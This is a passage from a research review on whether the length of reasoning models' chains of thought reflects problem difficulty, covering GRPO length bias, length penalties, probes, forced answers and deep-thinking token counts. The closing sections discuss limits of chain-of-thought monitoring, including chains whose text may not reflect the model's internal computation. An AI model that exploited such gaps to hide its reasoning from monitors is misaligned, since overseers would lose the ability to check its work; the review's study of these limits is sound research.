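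The size of the bias also depends on the starting model. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that wrong answers became much longer than right ones when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO, while training was more stable for a model distilled from R1. Relative to their average length, the Qwen model's attempts at a single question varied more than twice as much as the distilled model's, which makes GRPO's division by length matter more.

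### The mix of easy and hard training problems

If wrong answers lengthen responses, the choice of training problems should also affect response length. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that a hard training set produces more wrong attempts, which bias the model towards longer responses until it can solve most of the questions.

Developers often drop easy problems from the training data, because GRPO learns nothing from a problem that the model always solves. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, argue that the model then learns mostly from problems that need long solutions, associates reward with long text, and writes too much on every problem. If so, dropping easy problems does not tie length more closely to difficulty.

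The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, with GRPO on a set in which moderately easy problems were over-represented. They removed only the problems the model solved on all 16 attempts. A second stage used about 14,500 harder problems. Neither stage explicitly penalized length.

| Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after stage 1 | Tokens after stage 2 | Accuracy, before and after both stages |
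|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus (grade-school mathematics) | 1,792 | 2,124 | 1,893 | 89.1%, 89.0% |
| MATH500 | 5,466 | 3,575 | 3,162 | 97.6%, 95.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 8,882 | 6,926 | 6,290 | 67.2%, 70.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 21,090 | 10,604 | 9,368 | 73.3%, 70.0% |
| Omni-MATH-Hard (olympiad problems) | 29,642 | 12,380 | 11,612 | 4.6%, 47.4% |

Training left the five benchmarks in the same order by chain length, so a rank correlation across them would not have changed, but the differences in length shrank. The model wrote 16.5 times as much on the olympiad problems as on grade-school ones before training, and about six times as much afterwards. A chain of roughly 9,000 tokens was typical of a science question before training and of an AIME problem after it. The same length can therefore indicate a different level of difficulty after further training, even for a single model.

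It is less certain that the easy problems caused the change, because Bounhar and colleagues report no matching run without them. They capped responses at about 16,000 tokens during training, and over 15% of attempts hit the cap at first. Attempts cut off before the answer received no reward, so training strongly favored short responses. The second stage had the same cap but harder problems, and responses still got slightly shorter. The cap could therefore explain much of the drop. The large gain on olympiad problems may come partly from shorter responses, since the original model often wrote close to the 42,000-token limit used in testing.

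*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) provides some indirect support. Two models distilled from R1 produced shorter responses on MATH500 and AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning with no length penalty. Arora and Zanette suggest that this may be because the training problems were too easy or because the models had never had reinforcement learning before, but they leave the question open.

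### Fine-tuning on selected examples

Imitation gives researchers more direct control because they choose the examples. Zhang and colleagues used it to push models towards the additive lengths that their compute law requires. They paired mathematics questions from different categories and had a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 attempt each question and each pair eight times. For each pair, they then selected one correct answer to each question and one to the pair, so that the length of the pair's answer was as close as possible to the sum of the other two lengths. They fine-tuned four smaller models on the resulting 3,900 examples.

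The smallest DeepSeek model, which was the exception in the earlier tests, changed the most. Its error on pairs of questions fell from 0.528 to 0.314. Spearman's ρ between the number of steps and chain length rose from 0.875 to 0.977 over all the graded questions and from 0.151 to 0.914 on the code questions. The training examples included neither code nor long series of repeated operations, so the improvement carried over to problems unlike those in the training set.

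Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 52.4%. To check whether this gain came only from imitating a stronger teacher, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on correct answers chosen at random from the same attempts. That copy reached 49.3%. In the other three models, training on the selected examples also gave higher accuracy than training on random ones, by 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points. Selecting for additive lengths therefore seems to improve accuracy beyond what imitating the teacher does.

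The evidence that selecting the training examples strengthens the link between chain length and difficulty is weaker, because the main results don't include ρ for the copy trained on random examples. The teacher's chain lengths already followed the number of steps on code questions almost perfectly (ρ = 0.980), and any selection of its answers might have passed this pattern on to the small model. Fine-tuning on full chains may also have stopped the small model from doing the work for some code questions in its answer instead of in its chain. That would raise the correlation without making the model any better at judging how much to write.

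Fine-tuning can also make length nearly constant. In *m2sv*, Shin, Buriek and Molybog (2026) gave models a map of a road junction with lettered directions and a photograph taken there, and asked which way the camera was facing. They fine-tuned the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B on about 4,400 correct chains of thought from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then applied reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 34.3% to 39.8% after fine-tuning and to 43.9% after reinforcement learning. Guessing gives about 31%.

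Shin and colleagues tested whether chain length followed difficulty by dividing 200 junctions into three groups based on how long people typically took to answer. Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer chains for each harder group. Both fine-tuned versions of the 8B model wrote short chains of almost the same length for all three groups. Shin and colleagues conclude that adapting chain length and answering correctly are separable abilities.

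The training removed most of the variation in chain length and still improved accuracy. It didn't remove a correlation from this model, because the original model's chains were long and showed no consistent trend. The form of the training examples may explain why the lengths became more uniform. The example that Shin and colleagues print describes the photograph, checks each lettered direction in turn and gives the answer. A model that copies this layout will write about the same amount for any junction with the same number of directions, however hard the junction is to match to the photograph.

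Both studies fine-tuned small models on correct answers from a stronger model, and both small models became more accurate. In one study, chain-of-thought length came to follow difficulty much more closely, while in the other it hardly varied. We therefore can't predict whether length will follow difficulty just from knowing that a model learned from a stronger one and became more accurate.

### Length penalties and the choice to think

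Developers can also reward short chains directly. Arora and Zanette give a wrong answer nothing and a right answer

1 − α·σ[(length − mean)/SD],

where the mean and standard deviation (SD) come from the model's right answers to the same question, σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.2, a right answer one standard deviation longer than usual earns 0.85, and one that is as much shorter earns 0.95. A 10,000-token answer to a hard problem isn't penalised for being longer than the answers to easy ones, only for being longer than other right answers to that problem.

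This setting used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 22% fewer on AIME 2024 than the same training without a penalty, so the ratio of AIME to GSM8K lengths more than tripled. The formula doesn't account for difficulty, so the model could probably cut far more on easy problems before it started getting them wrong. Length is probably a better guide to how much the model needs to write after such training than before it. But Arora and Zanette trained and tested only on mathematics, so their results can't show whether the reduction adapts to other subjects.

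Other penalties make the reward itself depend on difficulty. In ALP, one of the methods that Nohara and colleagues compared, the penalty per token is proportional to the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, down to a minimum. A question that the model always solves has a penalty per token eight times as large as one it solves an eighth of the time. If a model trained this way writes more on questions it often fails, the reward trained it to do so, and the extra length is weak evidence of how much computation those questions need.

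The best strength for a length penalty varies between problem sets. When Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with ALP, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 24.7%, with responses of about 6,600 tokens. Training without a penalty gave 19.5% accuracy, with responses of more than 12,000 tokens. On AIME 2025, however, the same model's accuracy kept rising with response length over the whole range they tested. A penalty tuned on one set of problems may therefore shorten responses too much on a harder set.

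*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites evidence that training is more stable when a length penalty applies only to correct answers. Penalising long wrong answers as well could teach a model to give up quickly on hard problems, which would weaken or reverse the correlation.

A strong length penalty can remove the chain of thought altogether. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) trained models distilled from R1 on GSM8K with a length penalty, and most of their responses to GSM8K questions then had no marked thinking section. Any working that remains is in the answer, so a count of chain-of-thought tokens misses it.

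Some developers train models to choose between short and long reasoning. Thinkless models begin each response with a token that selects a short or a long form, and AdaptThink models learn to think only on difficult questions. There is little evidence about how well these policies work on kinds of problems that were not in the training data. Zhang and colleagues' graded questions offer one test because they include language and code. On code, the reasoning length of the 1.5B Thinkless model, which was trained on mathematics, tracked the number of steps much better than that of the DeepSeek model of the same size, though the two models differ in more than this policy. When a prompt contained two unrelated questions, AdaptThink 7B missed the expected total length by 33% on average, compared with 34% for the 7B DeepSeek model, which has no such policy.

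## Measurements inside the model and on shortened chains of thought

The length of a chain of thought gives the number of times the network ran while writing it, but not how many of those runs the answer depended on. Researchers have tried to find this out by reading the network's internal values as it writes, or by cutting the chain short and checking what the model would answer at that point.

### Reading the answer before the text gives it

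As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as which option the model will finally choose. To get a forced answer, researchers stop the chain of thought partway, insert a prompt for an immediate answer, and record which option gets the highest probability.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used both methods on a later version of DeepSeek-R1 and on GPT-OSS-120B. For comparison, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the chain so far and name the answer it had reached, if any. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, where many questions need only recall, and the harder GPQA-Diamond. The probes were trained on MMLU questions and combined activations from the whole chain so far. Probes that used activations from a single token did little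 better than guessing.

On MMLU, the probes and forced answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the chain, well before the text reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The gap in this table is the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rise along the chain. The last two columns show what happened when the researchers stopped the chain once the probe was confident enough. These columns come from *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work.

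| Model and questions | Gap | Tokens saved by stopping early | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is sharp for R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its gap on MMLU. A probe that stayed a constant distance ahead of the text reader would score zero on this measure, so R1's score of 0.012 doesn't mean that its text revealed everything the probe could read.

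With early stopping, R1 kept about a third of its tokens on MMLU and two-thirds on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that full chain length understates the difference between the two sets of questions. If its GPQA chains were five times as long as its MMLU chains, the parts before the stopping point would differ by a factor of about ten. The extra tokens on easy questions therefore weaken the link between length and difficulty but don't reverse it. Some of the later tokens were useful, since stopping early reduced accuracy on MMLU. Goodfire notes that continuing after the model is confident can be rational if only accuracy matters.

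Boppana and colleagues call a chain "performative" when the model's activations already strongly indicate an answer that hasn't yet appeared in the text. They cite Palod and colleagues' maze paper for the word, but that paper used it for traces whose length doesn't reflect computation adapted to the problem. A runaway trace on an open grid is performative in the maze paper's sense but not in the newer one, because the model never has an answer to state. R1's chains on MMLU can be performative in the newer sense and still be appropriately shorter than its chains on harder questions. Goodfire adds that the word doesn't imply deception.

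Phrases such as "wait" only modestly indicate whether a chain is performative. In the *Reasoning Theater* results for R1 on MMLU, changes of course made up 2.0% of steps when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% otherwise. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot.

### Is a readable answer a decision?

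Just before a chain of thought mentions an option, the activations must contain what the network needs to write that option's name. A probe could pick this up and seem to reveal a decision. To test for this, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes at the same positions, one to predict the next option mentioned and the other to predict the final answer. On a synthetic puzzle, just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, the next-option probe was right 96.6% of the time. The final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

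When they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, the order reversed. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option, and it was readable before the chain had mentioned any option. This setting is closer to that of Boppana and colleagues, so the objection doesn't overturn their result, but it does mean that a successful probe isn't always evidence of a decision.

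Han and colleagues also tried to reproduce the early reading of answers on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. A quarter of the way through the chain, their probe was right 29.4% of the time, barely better than always choosing the most common letter (26.7%). But the probe was given only 64 tokens at a time, and the model has about a hundredth of R1's parameters. Boppana and colleagues had found that the answer is harder to read early in smaller models, for which the same questions are harder.

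Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on model activations to predict whether a model would call an external tool. In some cases, the probes predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning. The researchers then altered the activations along the direction the probe had identified. This reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and also led to longer chains of thought, even though the problems hadn't changed.

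### The shortest chain that is enough

Researchers can also force a model to answer at points throughout a chain, which doesn't require a probe. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3-4B to answer after every sentence it wrote. The answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The 32% is an average over four kinds of task. The answer almost never changed when the task was to choose a tool from a list, but it changed in about half the chains on multiple-choice questions.

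*Thinking Past the Answer* uses this method to define a question's difficulty for a model as the number of steps in the shortest opening part of its chain, or prefix, from which a forced answer is correct. Anything the model writes after that prefix is overthinking, which is called "verbose" if the final answer is still right and "harmful" if it is wrong.

The researchers mainly tested models that reason about images. VL-Rethinker solved 62.7% of one set of visual questions without a chain of thought and 63.0% with its full chain. It would have solved 76.7% if it had always stopped at the first point in the chain where its answer was correct. The chain helped another model, R1-VL, much more. Its accuracy on visual mathematics problems rose from 26.2% without a chain to 52.8% with one.

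This definition separates difficulty from verbosity, but it probably underestimates difficulty. The researchers used the answer key to find the first correct prefix, so a lucky guess counts as a solution. A model that guessed independently among four options at ten stopping points would be right at least once 94% of the time. Real forced answers are more stable than independent guesses, but Datta and colleagues found about three brief flips per chain on multiple-choice and numerical questions. Luck can't fully explain harmful overthinking, because it was more common on questions without options (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). Requiring the answer to stay correct at the next few stopping points would give a safer estimate. The definition also gives no value for questions the model never solves, which are where runaway traces occur.

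*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) analysed 16 attempts per question from six models, whose chains averaged 8,281 tokens. The share of redundant tokens varied substantially even between one model's attempts at the same question, so a reader can't correct for overthinking by subtracting a standard percentage.

### Continuing a chain or starting again

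To find a sufficient prefix, researchers cut a chain at successive places and let the model continue from each one for a fixed number of tokens. If the model starts to succeed when it continues from token 2,000 with 1,024 more tokens, the first 2,000 tokens may have uncovered the key idea, or the remaining work may just have become short enough to fit into 1,024 tokens.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) separated these explanations by also giving the model a fresh start with the same total number of tokens, which would be 3,024 in this example. The study tested two small models on 89 mathematics problems, for 178 combinations. The prefix gave a large advantage that a fresh start couldn't match in only one of them. That count exaggerates how rare such cases are, because only 51 combinations could have shown a breakthrough partway through. In 84 of the others the model never reached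 the required success rate, and in the remaining 43 it did so from the first 16 tokens or fewer.

In the control, fresh starts with enough tokens usually reached the required success rate too, which is evidence against the idea that chains often contain a moment that makes an otherwise unreachable solution possible. The earlier tokens still helped, mostly by saving the model from repeating work. In the nine cases where Bulut could match the budgets exactly, continuing the chain beat starting again every time, by a median of 31 percentage points. Bulut had selected these cases because continuations from a late point often succeeded, so the typical advantage is probably smaller.

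The two models also differed in how much they gained from extra length. Bulut set aside the problems each model could solve almost immediately. On the rest, Ministral-3 solved none from scratch with 1,024 tokens but 79% with 8,192, while Gemma-4 solved 10% to 12% whatever the budget. A long chain from Ministral-3 on such a problem may therefore contain necessary work, while one from Gemma-4 is more likely to be a failure that more tokens wouldn't fix.

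### Difficulty in the activations

*DyCon* uses activations to predict how much more a model will write. Its researchers fitted a linear formula on 600 mathematics problems to predict the logarithm of the remaining length from the activations at each paragraph break. The predictions were close on new problems. The paper concludes that the activations encode the problem's changing difficulty, but it defines difficulty as remaining length. By that definition, an open grid would count as extremely hard whenever it produced a runaway trace.

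*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence that activations contain information about difficulty itself. It reports that a probe's estimate still correlated with difficulty after the researchers controlled for the prompt's length and topic. Models may therefore have the information needed to adjust the length of their chains of thought, whether or not they use it.

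Such a probe can predict success by picking up which problem the model is attempting rather than how the attempt is going. Bulut reconstructed an earlier experiment in which a probe predicted success from the first four tokens of a chain. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem, where 0.5 is chance. On a separate set of 192,315 R1 solutions, Bulut predicted each attempt's success from the other attempts at the same problem, without looking at the chain, and reached an AUROC of 0.873. A later check found some information about individual attempts, but it was small on average and concentrated in three problems that the model rarely failed.

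Length can distort internal measurements too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) treated the activations at successive tokens as points along a path and measured its directness, the straight-line distance between its ends divided by the distance travelled. Longer paths tend to be less direct simply because they have more steps. A random walk of n steps typically ends about √n steps from its start, so its directness is about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.01 for 10,000.

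The researchers estimated each problem's difficulty from the success rates of 32 models, then correlated it with directness before and after removing the part of directness that length predicted. For reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation changed from −0.73 to +0.41. Paths on harder problems were less direct overall, but more direct than their length would predict. In comparable models without reasoning training, the corrected correlation was close to zero (−0.04).

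This is some evidence that reasoning models do something different on harder programming problems, rather than just doing the same thing for longer. The result doesn't extend well to other subjects. In mathematics the corrected correlation was only +0.05, and on logic problems it was about the same with and without reasoning training (+0.26 and +0.24). Gjølbye and colleagues also found that the size of the correlation depended on how they corrected for length.

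### Counting deep-thinking tokens

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, propose replacing length with a measure of how much the network revises its prediction of each token across layers. They convert each layer's activations into a next-token prediction and compare it with the last layer's. A token counts as deep-thinking if the two become similar only in roughly the last 15% of layers. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in the response.

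Across eight model variants and four benchmarks, this ratio had an average Pearson correlation of 0.687 with accuracy, compared with −0.594 for length. The researchers sorted the responses into five groups and correlated the groups' averages, so each correlation came from only five points. The groups also mixed attempts at different questions, so both figures may partly reflect which questions were easy. If the ratio is higher on easy questions, it is a questionable measure of effort, since easy questions should need less.

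A better test compares attempts at the same question. Chen and colleagues took 48 attempts at each question, estimated each attempt's ratio from its first 50 tokens, and held a majority vote among the half with the highest ratios. With GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 94.7%, against 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and the method used about half as many tokens. The difference in accuracy is less than one problem out of 30, so the reduction in tokens is clearer than any gain in accuracy.

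The ratio can't replace length as a measure of the total work a model did, because a longer chain can have a lower ratio but more deep-thinking tokens. A chain of 10,000 tokens with a ratio of 15% contains 1,500 deep-thinking tokens, while one of 2,000 tokens with a ratio of 20% contains 400. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the deep-thinking label applies to too many tokens to identify the important ones by itself.

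None of these studies tests its measure on problems from a source known to be absent from the language model's training data. Some instead test probes on datasets that the probes weren't trained on. The probes that Boppana and colleagues trained on MMLU also worked on GPQA-Diamond, and further training on 20 examples barely improved them. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes worked reasonably well on new datasets in the same subject area but not consistently in other areas. In both studies, the new questions may have been as close to the language model's training data as the old ones.

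The maze models would allow a proper test. The Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned on Wilson mazes solves about half of the Drunkard's Walk mazes, so researchers could stop its reasoning at regular intervals on both kinds of maze and prompt it for a route. If it gave correct routes equally early on both, any extra length on the Drunkard's Walk mazes would be unnecessary. The same test on models trained with swapped traces would show whether their routes depend on tokens that describe a different maze.

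### What length allows an interpreter to say

Valmeekam and colleagues caution against over-interpreting chains of thought as evidence of human-like or algorithmic behaviour. Their strongest evidence is that small models solved mazes about as well after training on traces from other mazes as after training on the matching traces. A person or program that monitors chains of thought for mistakes or harmful intentions has to assume that the text means what it appears to mean, so relying on this monitoring is unsafe if the warning applies to large models.

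Other researchers find chains informative on hard tasks. A reader of R1's chains on GPQA-Diamond gained information about the final answer at nearly the same rate as a probe, which would be very unlikely if the text were as unrelated to the answer as a swapped trace is to its maze. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changing one step of a chain led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kinds of alteration also differed between these sets, but the rate still rose to 64.5% on harder arithmetic when the researchers changed only numbers.

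*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* is pessimistic about monitoring chains of thought because on easy tasks the chain has no influence on the answer, and on hard ones an error spreads before a monitor can intervene. The second point is too strong, because a monitor can check a finished chain before anyone acts on the answer, and the steps that influence the answer are the ones worth checking. A more serious limit is that altering the steps had much less effect on a reasoning model distilled from R1.

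These disagreements are mainly about what the text means, and its length supports narrower conclusions. A short chain means the model did little step-by-step work in writing, since 50 tokens can't record a search of 500 steps. If the answer is right, the model needed few written steps. A monitor then has little to read, regardless of what the network computed internally.

A long chain does not guarantee any minimum amount of useful work. It may contain necessary work, repeated checks of an answer that was available at the start, or a string of failed attempts. Forcing the model to answer at several points in the chain can help distinguish these cases. An answer that is right from the start and never changes suggests that the later reasoning was unnecessary, one that becomes right late and stays right suggests useful work, and one that never settles suggests that the model is having difficulty.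 Interpreting chain length on an unfamiliar kind of problem requires a check like this, because the proportions of unnecessary and useful work measured on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond may not apply.
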